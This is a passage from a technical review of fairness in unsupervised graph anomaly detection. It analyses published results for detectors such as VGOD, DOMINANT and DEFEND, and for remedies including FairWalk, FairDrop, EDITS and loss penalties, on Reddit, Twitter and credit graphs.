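On Reddit, spreading reduced the distance between the groups to about a fifth of its original value. If neighbours were independent, averaging over 122.5 of them would reduce individual variation to an eleventh, and the groups would be more than twice as easy to separate afterwards. But if the neighbours' values had a correlation of 0.1, variation would fall only to a third, and the groups would be harder to separate. The correlation could well be that high, because people who post in the same forum on the same day probably resemble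 each other. Reddit's low structural bias is therefore compatible with the groups becoming either easier or harder to separate.

Scaling also complicates comparisons between graphs. If the calculation divides each column by the square root of its summed squares, typical values shrink as the number of users grows. Twitter has 4.8 times as many users as Reddit, so this alone would make Twitter's attribute bias about 2.2 times smaller, close to the published ratio of 2.4. But size does not explain the whole table, because Pokec-z has fewer users than Reddit and a much lower attribute bias.

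### Features or edges

Detectors that ignore edges give more direct evidence. Neo and colleagues ran several in an appendix, including four that use only the feature table. ECOD flags users with extreme values, column by column. VAE reconstructs each user's features and scores the error. Isolation forest, the type of method behind Denmark's "Really Single", finds users who are easy to separate from the rest. LOF compares how crowded the feature space is around a user with how crowded it is around the user's nearest neighbours there.

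The researchers ran each detector on the users' own features and then on coordinates that FairWalk computed from the edges. FairWalk takes random walks through the graph and gives similar coordinates to users who often appear on the same walks. It uses political leaning to steer the walks towards the smaller camp, but it doesn't use the users' posts.

| Graph | Detector | AUC-ROC, own features | AUC-ROC, edge coordinates | Opportunity gap, own features | Opportunity gap, edge coordinates |
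|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | ECOD | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.098 | 0.467 |
| Reddit | VAE | 0.580 | 0.735 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Reddit | Isolation forest | 0.580 | 0.725 | 0.095 | 0.428 |
| Reddit | LOF | 0.597 | 0.614 | 0.088 | 0.162 |
| Twitter | ECOD | 0.454 | 0.704 | 0.018 | 0.157 |
| Twitter | VAE | 0.456 | 0.708 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| Twitter | Isolation forest | 0.461 | 0.699 | 0.015 | 0.145 |
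| Twitter | LOF | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The results in the columns for own features partly support Neo and colleagues' explanation. Without access to edges, three of the four detectors had gaps more than five times as wide on Reddit as on Twitter, so the features either carry more political information on Reddit or carry it in a form these methods react to.

But a gap of about 0.1 is far below VGOD's 0.472. Edge coordinates alone raised both the gaps and the accuracy of ECOD and VAE to VGOD's level. With edge coordinates, the gaps were also about three times as large on Reddit as on Twitter, although Reddit has the lower measured structural bias. If that measure captured what detectors extract from edges, Twitter should have had the larger gaps. In the appendix, Neo and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to structural bias that enters the features through the coordinates, which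 is hard to reconcile with the main text's emphasis on attributes.

This is the best evidence in the benchmark that the network carries enough information to produce wide gaps between the camps, but it does not prove that VGOD's gap came through the edges. FairWalk uses political leaning, so the coordinates could contain traces of it. The coordinates also replaced 385 columns with 64, which changes how these detectors behave whatever the columns contain. The same coordinates narrowed the gaps of all four graph detectors.

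DOMINANT, which averages features over neighbours, had a smaller opportunity gap than the four feature-only methods on Reddit (0.057 against 0.088 to 0.098) but a larger one on Twitter (0.044 against at most 0.029). These results do not show that averaging over neighbours always increases bias, so the claim that edges are the main channel fits VGOD and the coordinate experiment better than it fits DOMINANT and CONAD. A detector that responds to the mix of nodes in a neighbourhood, as VGOD's variance model does, may be affected by political sorting in a way that a reconstruction method is not.

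### Gender and age on Twitter

Neo and colleagues also measured the opportunity gaps on Twitter with gender or age as the sensitive attribute, using a model called M3 to infer gender and age band from each profile. They could not measure these gaps on Reddit, where accounts usually lack the names, biographies and profile pictures that M3 needs.

The gaps were wider for political leaning than for gender and age, which the researchers give as a reason for using it in their main tests. Accuracy stayed about the same because the experiment changed neither the features nor the edges and mostly regrouped the same scores by a different attribute. The gaps for gender and age are more likely narrower because those attributes have less to do with sharing misinformation than because the detectors found less information about them, since the Twitter features include both as columns that the detectors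 could use.

Errors in the inferred attributes also make gaps look smaller. Suppose women and men are equally numerous among the spreaders, and the tool assigns the wrong gender to 10 percent of each. The measured gap is then 80 percent of the true one, because each measured group contains some members of the other. For age, M3 sorts users into four bands, but the gap compares two groups, so the result depends on where the researchers draw the line between young and old.

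### Planted outliers in credit and bail records

In the Reddit and Twitter data, misinformation is more common in one camp, a complication that planted outliers can avoid. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* tests three unmodified detectors on the German, Bail and Credit graphs, with 5 percent of nodes turned into structural outliers. The researchers fully connect small groups of nodes, then remove some of the new edges at random. If they pick the nodes without regard to gender, race or age, the outlier rate is about the same in every group, and a wide opportunity gap cannot come from differences in conduct.

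The three detectors are DOMINANT; DONE, which uses separate autoencoders for the edges and the features; and GADNR, which rebuilds a node's whole neighbourhood. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Graph | Sensitive attribute | Detector | AUC-ROC (%) | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gender | DOMINANT | 55.62 | 1.96 | 12.07 |
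| German | Gender | DONE | 51.53 | 1.64 | 2.07 |
| German | Gender | GADNR | 55.31 | 1.64 | 11.20 |
| Bail | Race | DOMINANT | 57.38 | 0.84 | 2.64 |
| Bail | Race | DONE | 53.28 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Bail | Race | GADNR | 58.50 | 0.75 | 5.76 |
| Credit | Age | DOMINANT | 59.15 | 3.04 | 12.75 |
| Credit | Age | DONE | 85.56 | 2.68 | 28.88 |

GADNR was numerically unstable on Credit, so there is no result for it. Most of the other detectors were barely better than chance. DONE on Credit was the exception, with an AUC-ROC of 85.56 percent, but it also had by far the widest opportunity gap. VGOD showed a similar pattern on Reddit, but higher accuracy did not always come with a wider gap. On the paper's artificial graph, DONE was again the most accurate of the three, at 82.08 percent, and had the smallest opportunity gap, at 5.16 points.

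The gap on Credit is wide even though the outliers were planted. One explanation is that the age groups differ in their usual number of edges. Fifteen extra edges are easier to notice on an account that had ten than on one that had 200. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, the same misconduct is easier to hide in one age group than in another.

When 5 percent of each group are outliers, a 28.88-point difference in the share of outliers caught adds only 1.4 points to the parity gap, which is the difference in the share of each group flagged. An auditor who looked only at flag rates would find DONE slightly fairer than DOMINANT on Credit.

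The German dataset has few outliers, which limits what its results can support. Five percent of 1,000 borrowers is 50 outliers. If three in ten borrowers are women, about 15 of the outliers are women, and each additional woman a detector catches raises the women's detection rate by almost seven points. DOMINANT's gap of 12.07 points then amounts to about two people. A narrow gap would be equally weak evidence of fairness. *FairSNA* raises the same concern about the early comparison of classic detectors, where having few outliers could make unfair results look fair.

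## Remedies that change the edges or the averaging

If group information reaches a detector through the edges, a developer can change the edges or how the network averages along them. Researchers designed most methods of both kinds to predict labels or recommend friends. Of the methods below, only FairWalk and EDITS have published results in graph anomaly detection.

### Rebalanced random walks

*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) changes how random walks explore the graph but leaves the graph itself unchanged. It builds on node2vec, which computes coordinates from random walks much as DeepWalk does. An ordinary walk moves to any neighbour with equal probability. FairWalk first picks one of the groups present among the neighbours, each with equal probability, and then picks a neighbour from that group. It takes in the edges and each node's group and returns coordinates that another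 model can use as features.

If someone has nine contacts from their own group and one from the other, an ordinary walk moves to the outsider 10 percent of the time and FairWalk does so 50 percent of the time, giving that one contact as much weight as the other nine together. FairWalk has no effect on steps from a person whose contacts all belong to one group. This was true of every minority member in the earlier example of a divided graph, so FairWalk would not alter any step that starts from one of them.

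Rahman and colleagues tested the method on friend recommendations for Instagram users in Los Angeles and London, with gender and race inferred from profile pictures. They measured bias as the variance of recommendation rates across pairs of groups, such as woman to man or man to man. It fell by 61 percent for gender and 68 percent for race in Los Angeles, and by 91 percent for gender and 61 percent for race in London. Variance is an average of squared differences, so a 61 percent fall means the typical difference shrank by about 38 percent.

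### Dropping same-group edges

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) deletes edges at random, removing those within a group more often than those between groups. It takes in the adjacency matrix, each node's group and a strength δ between 0 and 1/2. Each round of training starts from the full graph with new random draws. FairDrop keeps a same-group edge with probability 1/2 − δ and a mixed edge with probability 1/2 + δ, then returns the thinned graph.

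The table applies this to the earlier platform with 100 accounts and 400 edges, 320 of which connect accounts in the same group. The last column is k(2h − 1)², the measure from the discussion of averaging, where k is the average number of neighbours. When this value is above 1, one round of averaging makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

| Strength δ | Same-group edges kept | Mixed edges kept | h | Average neighbours k | k(2h − 1)² |
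|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 320 | 80 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.88 |
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.44 |
| 0.15 | 112 | 52 | 0.68 | 3.3 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 64 | 64 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.60 |

Spinelli and colleagues treat a larger δ as a stronger push towards fairness, but by this measure the best setting is δ = h − 1/2, which leaves equal numbers of both kinds of edge. A larger δ brings group information back, because neighbours who all come from the other group reveal a person's group as well as neighbours who all come from their own. The best setting also removes about two thirds of the edges, and it balances the graph only as a whole. Someone whose contacts were already evenly mixed ends up with 20 percent from their own group.

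Spinelli and colleagues report that FairDrop causes a small or negligible loss of accuracy in link prediction. They note that it does not address bias in the features and suggest combining it with other methods. Wang and colleagues argue that randomly deleting edges distorts the data a model learns from. In their tests, a graph generator trained on FairDrop's output did not balance accuracy and fairness well.

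### Learned rewiring of edges and features

*EDITS* (2021) replaces the random choices with an optimisation. It takes the adjacency matrix, the feature table and everyone's group, and uses gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to lower the attribute bias and structural bias described in the previous section. It returns an edited feature table and a graph with some edges removed and others added. Neither bias measure uses anomaly labels, so any detector can run on the result.

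As with the Reddit figures, a lower value does not guarantee that groups are harder to tell apart. The edits can also be very large. Neo and colleagues report that EDITS needed to add about 97 million edges to the Reddit graph, which has 1.2 million. The graph's 9,892 users form only 97.8 million ordered pairs, so the edited graph would link almost every pair of users. Averaging over it would give every user nearly the same neighbourhood, hiding group membership along with everything else about a user's contacts.

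### Averaging with a fairness penalty

Ordinary averaging already amounts to a step towards making neighbours alike, so a designer can add fairness to the quantity that the step minimises. *FMP*, the preprint that derived the condition under which averaging amplifies bias, does this. It looks for a table F of new node descriptions, with one row per node and one column per class, that minimises

(λₛ/2) · tr(Fᵀ L̃ F) + ½ ‖F − X‖² + λ_f · ‖Δ · softmax(F)‖₁

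- **Smoothness over edges.** L̃ is the identity matrix minus the normalised adjacency matrix. The expression tr(Fᵀ L̃ F) is the total difference between neighbours from the four-account example. A larger λₛ makes neighbours more alike.
- **Closeness to the original.** X holds the node's own features after a learned transformation. This term stops the smoothing from erasing them.
- **Difference in group means.** Softmax turns each row of F into class probabilities. Δ is a list of weights that subtracts one group's average from the other's. The double bars with subscript 1 add up the absolute differences over the classes.

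Suppose two people in one group have positive-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two in the other have 0.4 and 0.2. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.3, a difference of 0.5. The averages for the negative class also differ by 0.5, so the penalty is λ_f × (0.5 + 0.5) = λ_f.

The method transforms the features, averages them along the edges and then shifts the result to shrink the penalty. Because Δ is part of the calculation, the model needs to know people's groups at prediction time as well as during training. A small penalty also doesn't guarantee a small demographic parity gap, because the penalty is based on probabilities and the gap is based on decisions. If one group has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 and the other has 0.9 and 0.3, both average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 gives a positive prediction to everyone in the first group and only half of the second.

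Lu and colleagues later compared fair message passing with a plain graph convolutional network (GCN). Fair message passing reduced the parity gap from 14.68 to 3.51 points on Income, from 3.45 to 1.18 on Credit and from 9.50 to 7.68 on NBA. The gap barely changed on German and rose from 1.56 to 2.75 on Pokec-n. It rose there even though the method is meant to address strong sorting, and Pokec-n is the most strongly sorted of these graphs for which homophily is known.

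### Matching whole distributions

*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the smoothness and closeness terms and replaces the difference in means with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD adds the average similarity within each of the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, where similarity is exp(−α × squared distance). MMD is zero when the groups have identical distributions, and it can detect a difference in spread that a comparison of means would miss.

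One gradient step on this objective gives the method's update, called GMMD:

new F = (1 − γ) · Â F + 4γλ_f α · P F + γX

The first part is ordinary averaging with the normalised adjacency matrix Â, and the last part adds back some of the original features. P is a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes, linked or not. The entry is positive for two people from different groups and negative for two from the same group. Each person's description therefore moves towards those of similar people in the other group and away from those of similar people in their own.

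If all pairs are about equally similar, the P term shifts each member's description by the difference between the two group averages, divided by the size of the member's own group. With 13 minority and 87 majority members, a minority member's description moves 6.7 times as far as a majority member's. When the groups are far apart, similarity across groups is close to zero, so the shift almost disappears.

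For the 47,712 Twitter accounts, P would have about 2.3 billion entries. The paper also proposes a simpler variant, GMMD-S, and reports that both versions improve fairness while keeping accuracy high. The paper's theoretical guarantee is the loose upper bound from the discussion of averaging.

### Reweighting edges by structural entropy

*FairGSE* (2025) aims to narrow the gaps without the false-positive shortcut, in which a model looks fair because it predicts the positive class for nearly everyone. It gives every existing edge a trainable weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to maximise a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy:

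H = − Σ over groups (Vᵢ/V) Σ over members (d/Vᵢ) log₂(d/Vᵢ) − Σ over groups (gᵢ/V) log₂(Vᵢ/V)

Here d is a node's total edge weight, Vᵢ is the sum of d over group i, V is the sum over the whole graph, and gᵢ is the weight of the edges that leave group i. The first sum is large when edge weight is spread evenly within each group, and the second is large when much of the weight crosses between groups. On the platform with 100 accounts, if every account has eight edges, the first sum is 5.64 and the second is 0.20. Even if half the edges crossed between groups, the second would be 0.50, so evenness within groups contributes most of the total.

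Changing the edge weights freely could destroy useful structure, so a further loss term keeps each node's description on the reweighted graph close to its description on a reference graph. The reference graph starts as the original and moves 0.01 percent of the way towards the reweighted one in each round. The network makes its predictions on this reference graph, which would still be about 90 percent original after 1,000 rounds, so most of the benefit probably comes from what the network learned in training rather than from different averaging during prediction.

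The paper proves that the parity gap is at most √(2(Hmax − H)), and gives the same limit for the equal opportunity gap. But in the published formula, Hmax is log₂ of the number of nodes plus the entropy of the group shares. H is at most log₂ of the number of nodes, so Hmax − H is never less than the entropy of the group shares. With two equal groups, the limit is at least √2, or about 1.41, although no gap can exceed 1. On Credit, where the smaller age group has about 9 percent of the borrowers, the limit is at least 0.93. The bound on the false-positive rate contains the same term. That bound could not be below 100 percent for every classifier anyway, because one that always predicts "positive" has a false-positive rate of 100 percent whatever the edges.

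The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On Credit, the parity gap fell from 14.63 points for the plain network to 5.09, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 12.31 to 3.37. AUC-ROC stayed about the same, at 74.53 percent against 74.07. The false-positive rate fell from 45.96 to 41.45 percent, but the plain network's rate varied by 11 points between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the rate did not rise, whereas it did with several rival methods. On Pokec-n, the false-positive rate fell from 27.06 to 18.46 percent and the parity gap from 1.68 to 0.90. When the researchers removed the component that learns edge weights, the gaps on Credit stayed small but the false-positive rate was much higher, which supports their claim that the reweighting keeps that rate down.

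### Filtering hubs and triangles

The subgraph filter that Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, described in the discussion of averaging, weakens only same-group edges that touch a high-degree node (a hub) or belong to a triangle. They reason that hubs spread information to many neighbourhoods and that triangles circulate it among the same nodes. At every averaging step, each of these edges gets weight 0 with probability p and a reduced weight γ otherwise. The method also penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, phasing in this penalty over the first 100 training rounds. It needs people's groups only in training, an advantage over fair message passing for a platform that may not store them.

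The filter is less selective than its description suggests. Lu and colleagues tried hub thresholds between the 40th and 60th percentiles of degree, so roughly half of all nodes count as hubs, and most edges touch at least one. The filter is also mild, since a marked edge keeps 49 percent of its weight on average even at the strongest settings, p = 0.3 and γ = 0.7. On Pokec-n, where 95.3 percent of edges join people from the same region, these settings would still leave about 91 percent of the total weight on same-region edges.

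The table compares the full method with a plain GCN on all five graphs. The last column shows the parity gap with the filter but without the penalty. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Graph | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, full method | Parity gap, GCN | Parity gap, full method | Opportunity gap, GCN | Opportunity gap, full method | Parity gap, filter without penalty |
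|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.53 | 72.15 | 9.50 | 2.29 | 13.86 | 9.10 | 6.54 |
| German | 65.12 | 70.56 | 6.45 | 3.12 | 4.22 | 6.44 | 4.47 |
| Credit | 66.03 | 72.51 | 3.45 | 1.48 | 6.42 | 2.81 | 8.91 |
| Income | 63.83 | 74.58 | 14.68 | 3.38 | 13.00 | 3.06 | 21.84 |
| Pokec-n | 84.91 | 91.31 | 1.56 | 1.11 | 2.82 | 3.26 | 0.57 |

The parity gap narrowed on every graph, while the opportunity gap widened on German and Pokec-n. On Credit and Income the penalty accounts for the narrower gaps, since the filter alone left them wider than the plain GCN's. Marking every same-group edge, without regard to hubs or triangles, gave smaller parity gaps than the full rule on German, Credit and Income, but a larger one on NBA (4.44 against 2.29). The gains in accuracy over the GCN probably come from parts of the design other than the filter, including extra layers and normalisation, since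 the network was 72.13 percent accurate on NBA without the filter. On German, where 70 percent of borrowers have good credit, always predicting good credit would be about as accurate as the full method. Lu and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, which would show whether the model was doing this.

### FairWalk in anomaly detection

To use FairWalk with a detector, Neo and colleagues replaced the feature table with FairWalk's coordinates. The detector no longer uses what people posted, but it still compares them with their neighbours along the original edges. Chang and colleagues report the effect on four detectors. On Reddit, DOMINANT's parity gap fell from 13.20 to 2.45 points, while its AUC-ROC fell from 60.82 to 51.26 percent, close to chance. Its average precision was 14.55 percent, compared with about 13.7 percent for a random ranking.

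A nearly random detector treats groups almost equally simply because its rankings are nearly random, so deliberate randomness is a useful comparison. If a platform used DOMINANT's original ranking 11.6 percent of the time and a random ranking otherwise, its average AUC-ROC would also be 51.26 percent, and its average difference in flag rates would be 0.116 × 13.20 = 1.54 points. The last column of the table gives this difference for each detector that started above chance.

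| Graph | Detector | AUC-ROC before | AUC-ROC with FairWalk | Parity gap before | Parity gap with FairWalk | Parity gap from random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | DOMINANT | 60.82 | 51.26 | 13.20 | 2.45 | 1.54 |
| Reddit | CONAD | 60.81 | 51.26 | 13.32 | 2.49 | 1.55 |
| Reddit | VGOD | 72.01 | 67.08 | 42.47 | 31.99 | 32.96 |
| Twitter | DOMINANT | 56.49 | 53.06 | 4.33 | 1.32 | 2.04 |
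| Twitter | CONAD | 56.12 | 53.36 | 4.08 | 1.30 | 2.24 |
| Twitter | VGOD | 73.59 | 60.21 | 12.56 | 9.84 | 5.44 |

Published gaps are averages of absolute values across runs, which slightly inflates small gaps, so differences of a point or less mean little. FairWalk still did clearly worse than random mixing for VGOD on Twitter, and it did not do clearly better anywhere. On Credit, FairWalk raised VGOD's parity gap from 17.54 to 31.57 points and lowered its AUC-ROC from 54.81 to 49.33.

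The results for ECOD and the other edge-free detectors showed that the coordinates still carry political information. With the coordinates, DONE also became slightly more accurate on Reddit, and its opportunity gap rose from 0.068 to 0.148. DOMINANT therefore seems to have a narrow gap because it extracts nothing useful from the coordinates.

### Two studies of EDITS that disagree

On Reddit, EDITS ran out of memory with all four detectors in Neo and colleagues' tests and with three of the four in Chang and colleagues' tests. With the fourth, CoLA, AUC-ROC rose from 45.20 to 54.41 percent, but the parity gap also rose, from 4.95 to 23.74 points.

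Both studies got results on Twitter, and they agree that EDITS narrowed CoLA's gaps and widened VGOD's. Chang and colleagues found that EDITS raised VGOD's AUC-ROC from 73.59 to 82.06 percent but nearly doubled its opportunity gap, from 11.49 to 22.32 points. The studies disagree about DOMINANT and CONAD. Neo and colleagues found that both became more accurate and less fair with EDITS. Chang and colleagues found that both became less accurate and fairer, with DOMINANT's AUC-ROC falling from 56.49 to 53.79 percent and its parity gap from 4.33 to 2.63 points. The two studies' figures for these detectors without EDITS are almost identical, so the most likely cause of the disagreement is a difference in how they ran EDITS.

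The appendix of Neo and colleagues suggests that the harm from EDITS comes from its changes to edges, although they suspect its changes to features. EDITS hardly affected detectors that use only the feature table. ECOD's opportunity gap stayed at 0.018 and VAE's at 0.019. The gap of DONE, which also uses edges, rose from 0.025 to 0.088. Chang and colleagues found that, on Credit, EDITS widened the parity gaps of three of the four detectors and left all four with an AUC-ROC below 50 percent.

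### When one edge reveals both the group and the anomaly

Chang and colleagues point out that an edge can both show that two people belong to the same group and form part of a suspicious pattern. Any method that edits edges for fairness before detection may therefore remove evidence of that pattern.

Suppose 15 bot accounts all link to one another, which makes 105 edges. If they all belong to one group, FairDrop with δ = 0.3 keeps about 21 of the edges. If eight belong to one group and seven to the other, it keeps about 55, because 56 of the edges connect different groups and FairDrop keeps those more often. The single-group bots therefore become much harder to spot than the mixed ones, although they behave identically. Subgraph filtering has the same weakness, since every edge between the single-group bots joins two members of the same group and lies in a triangle.

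The same deletions can protect innocent people. Several generations of a family who share an address and know the same people also form a dense same-group cluster, and deleting some of its edges makes them look less unusual. The family's edges look like the bot ring's. A supervised model could learn from known cases which edges to keep, but an unsupervised detector has no known cases, and its developer has no labels to use in choosing δ.

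Dropping edges may also leave the same people flagged. In the earlier toy model of DOMINANT, someone with 30 percent same-group contacts had a squared error 49 times that of someone with 90 percent. With δ = 0.3, FairDrop reduces those shares to about 10 and 69 percent, and the errors become 3.26 and 0.38. The ratio shrinks to about 9, but the order stays the same for any δ below 1/2, so a detector that flags the highest scores would still pick the people with the smallest share of same-group contacts.

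## Detectors built to keep group information out of the score

Changing the edges can leave the same people at the top of the suspicion ranking, so some researchers change what the detector learns instead. The simplest way is to add to the training loss a penalty that grows when the detector treats the groups differently.

### Penalties on the detector's loss

Neo and colleagues added three such penalties to their four detectors. Each detector then minimises its own loss plus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

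The HIN penalty squares the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities of being an anomaly. If the averages are 0.10 and 0.30, the square is 0.04. The penalty adds this square once for the anomalous class and once for the normal class, for a total of 0.08. The penalty is zero when the averages are equal, so it targets demographic parity.

The Correlation penalty is the cosine between two lists with one entry per account, the reconstruction errors and the groups (coded 0 and 1):

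|err · s| / √((err · err)(s · s))

Errors are never negative, so the cosine reaches zero only if the detector rebuilds every member of group 1 perfectly. When all accounts have the same error, the cosine equals the square root of group 1's share of the accounts, or 0.36 if that share is 13 percent. Equal errors therefore don't minimize the cosine, and a large enough λ pushes group 1's errors below everyone else's.

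Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu designed FairOD in 2021 for data without edges. Its purpose is to reduce the correlation between errors and groups, but the formula that Neo and colleagues give does not measure that:

|(1 − 1/n)² · (Σ errᵢ)(Σ sᵢ) / (σ_err σ_s)|

FairOD's penalty formula multiplies the total error by the size of group 1 and never pairs an account's error with that account's own group. Suppose four accounts have errors of 1, 1, 3 and 3. The correlation between error and group is 1 if the last two accounts belong to group 1 and 0 if the second and fourth do, but the formula gives 18 in both cases. The group terms are constants during training, so the penalty acts only on the ratio of the errors' mean to their standard deviation. Neo and colleagues also point out that the formula has no direct link to the sensitive attribute, and they suggest this is the reason FairOD gave a worse trade-off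 than the other two.

A detector trained only to equalise flag rates could flag the right number of people in each group but choose them badly. FairOD therefore adds a second term, ADCG, which rewards the detector for keeping the accounts with the highest original errors at the top of their own group. The credit shrinks from 1 for first place to 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Neo and colleagues also combined ADCG with HIN to improve equal opportunity, because directly penalising the equal-opportunity gap requires labels. But ADCG only preserves the original order within each group, including its mistakes.

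Stronger penalties generally narrowed the opportunity gap and lowered AUC-ROC. For CONAD on Reddit, raising the weight on ADCG narrowed the gap faster than raising λ did, and small weights slightly improved accuracy. CoLA's results varied widely between runs because it has no reconstruction error for the penalties to act on. When Neo and colleagues plotted all combinations of detector and penalty, most lay along a straight line, with accuracy and unfairness falling together.

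Random mixing, the comparison used earlier for FairWalk, also produces a straight line. Chang and colleagues published the figures needed for this comparison for VGOD, the detector with the widest gaps. The last column below shows the parity gap that remains when random mixing lowers AUPRC, a measure of precision near the top of the ranking, as much as the penalty did. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

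| Graph | Penalty on VGOD | AUC-ROC | AUPRC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | Parity gap from random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | None | 72.01 | 39.38 | 42.47 | 46.79 | – |
| Reddit | FairOD | 71.65 | 30.40 | 28.66 | 37.74 | 27.6 |
| Reddit | HIN | 72.66 | 26.18 | 17.92 | 30.39 | 20.7 |
| Reddit | Correlation | 75.68 | 31.09 | 32.42 | 42.72 | 28.8 |
| Twitter | None | 73.59 | 16.02 | 12.56 | 11.49 | – |
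| Twitter | FairOD | 76.27 | 15.56 | 9.75 | 5.61 | 11.9 |
| Twitter | HIN | 81.58 | 18.86 | 12.52 | 9.32 | – |
| Twitter | Correlation | 71.78 | 11.80 | 5.22 | 0.76 | 6.9 |

On Reddit, the penalties barely lowered AUC-ROC, but they cut AUPRC by between a fifth and a third, and the parity gaps were close to those from random mixing. The penalties did better on Twitter, where Correlation nearly closed the opportunity gap and FairOD narrowed both gaps with little loss of accuracy. On Reddit, they had almost no effect on DOMINANT, whose parity gap was 13.20 points without them and between 12.27 and 13.38 with them.

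### DEFEND: separating the group from the rest

Chang and colleagues designed DEFEND specifically for unsupervised graph anomaly detection. Its training has two stages.

In the first, a two-layer graph convolutional network takes in the features and the edges and describes each account in two parts. One part, z_s, is a single number that should contain only the group. The other, z_x, is a list of numbers that should contain everything else. The training loss combines four aims:

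- z_x and z_s together allow decoders to rebuild the account's features and edges.
- The distribution of the descriptions stays close to a simple reference distribution, as in other variational autoencoders.
- z_s predicts the recorded group.
- z_x and z_s are statistically independent.

A second network, the adversary, enforces the last aim. It receives one z_x and one z_s and predicts whether they come from the same account or from two different ones. If z_x reveals the group, some pairs from different accounts will be easy to spot because their z_x and z_s indicate different groups. The encoder therefore learns to remove the information that helps the adversary tell the pairs apart.

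This signal is weaker when one group is small, which makes the same leak harder to detect. Suppose z_x still reveals the group perfectly and half of the adversary's pairs are mixed, so that guessing is right 50 percent of the time. With two equal groups, half of the mixed pairs clash, and the adversary can be right at most 75 percent of the time. On Reddit, where the smaller political camp has 13 percent of the users, only 23 percent of the mixed pairs clash, and the adversary can be right at most 61 percent of the time.

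The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a new decoder, an ordinary neural network that does not use edges, to rebuild only the features. The decoder receives z_x together with the z_s of a randomly chosen account, so it cannot rely on the person's real group. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt features. A further penalty discourages correlation between this score and z_s.

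Without this penalty, removing group information from the description could itself make the minority look anomalous. In the earlier example of a feature that was 0 for majority members and 1 for a 13 percent minority, rebuilding 0.13 for everyone gave the minority 45 times the majority's squared error. Chang and colleagues introduce the penalty to counter this problem. In the example, rebuilding 0.5 for everyone gives both groups an error of 0.25, but it more than doubles the average error, from 0.113, because the decoder now describes majority members much worse.

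The penalty's published formula has the same flaw as FairOD's, because it multiplies two totals instead of pairing each account's error with its group. The weights suggest that the code does not compute an ordinary correlation either. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and Chang and colleagues multiply the penalty by between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹ before adding it to an error summed over thousands of accounts. An ordinary correlation would have no visible effect at that weight, yet the penalty changes the results a great deal. It is therefore unclear how the penalty narrows the gaps.

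### What DEFEND achieved

The table compares DEFEND with two unmodified detectors, averaged over ten runs. On Credit, the anomalies here are people who defaulted on a payment.

| Graph | Detector | AUC-ROC | AUPRC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | DEFEND | 75.59 | 11.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Twitter | VGOD | 73.59 | 16.02 | 12.56 | 11.49 |
| Twitter | DOMINANT | 56.49 | 8.92 | 4.33 | 4.51 |
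| Reddit | DEFEND | 60.67 | 16.46 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Reddit | VGOD | 72.01 | 39.38 | 42.47 | 46.79 |
| Reddit | DOMINANT | 60.82 | 20.02 | 13.20 | 5.59 |
| Credit | DEFEND | 55.41 | 23.70 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| Credit | VGOD | 54.81 | 26.02 | 17.54 | 13.59 |
| Credit | DOMINANT | 52.34 | 25.28 | 1.63 | 2.34 |

DEFEND's clearest success was on Twitter, where its AUC-ROC was slightly higher than VGOD's and its parity gap was under one point. Its AUPRC was lower than VGOD's, but mixing VGOD with random rankings until its AUPRC matched DEFEND's would still leave a parity gap of about 7 points. On Reddit, the same mixing would leave a gap of 4.6 points, compared with DEFEND's 0.94, so random mixing does not explain DEFEND's smaller gap on either dataset.

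But DEFEND's precision on Reddit was poor. Its AUC-ROC matched DOMINANT's, while its AUPRC was 16.46 percent, not far above the 13.7 percent of a random ranking. An investigator starting at the top of its list would find fewer spreaders than with DOMINANT. On Credit, DEFEND showed no clear gain over DOMINANT. The gaps were similar, DEFEND's three-point advantage in AUC-ROC was smaller than DOMINANT's variation between runs, and its AUPRC was barely above the 22 percent of a random ranking.

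Chang and colleagues rank the methods partly by a composite score that adds up the differences from DEFEND on all four measures, so a one-point gain in AUC-ROC offsets a one-point wider parity gap. By this score, the closest rival on Twitter is VGOD with the HIN penalty, which trails DEFEND by 7.33. It scored 6 and 7 points higher on the two accuracy measures, but its fairness gaps were 12 and 9 points wider. A platform that gave accuracy enough extra weight would rank it above DEFEND.

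False-positive rates can differ between groups even when both gaps are near zero, as in the earlier example of equal flag and catch rates. Chang and colleagues do not report false-positive rates.

### Which parts of DEFEND matter

Chang and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time.

| Version | Reddit AUC-ROC | Reddit parity gap | Twitter AUC-ROC | Twitter parity gap | Credit AUC-ROC | Credit parity gap |
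|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEFEND | 60.67 | 0.94 | 75.59 | 0.72 | 55.41 | 1.78 |
| No correlation penalty | 64.54 | 13.95 | 87.58 | 15.86 | 67.23 | 18.42 |
| No split into two parts | 64.41 | 14.36 | 87.44 | 15.53 | 67.60 | 18.98 |
| No adversary | 60.44 | 1.64 | 83.29 | 8.89 | 54.69 | 1.56 |
| Edge errors added | 54.74 | 0.90 | 50.15 | 1.28 | 49.08 | 1.33 |

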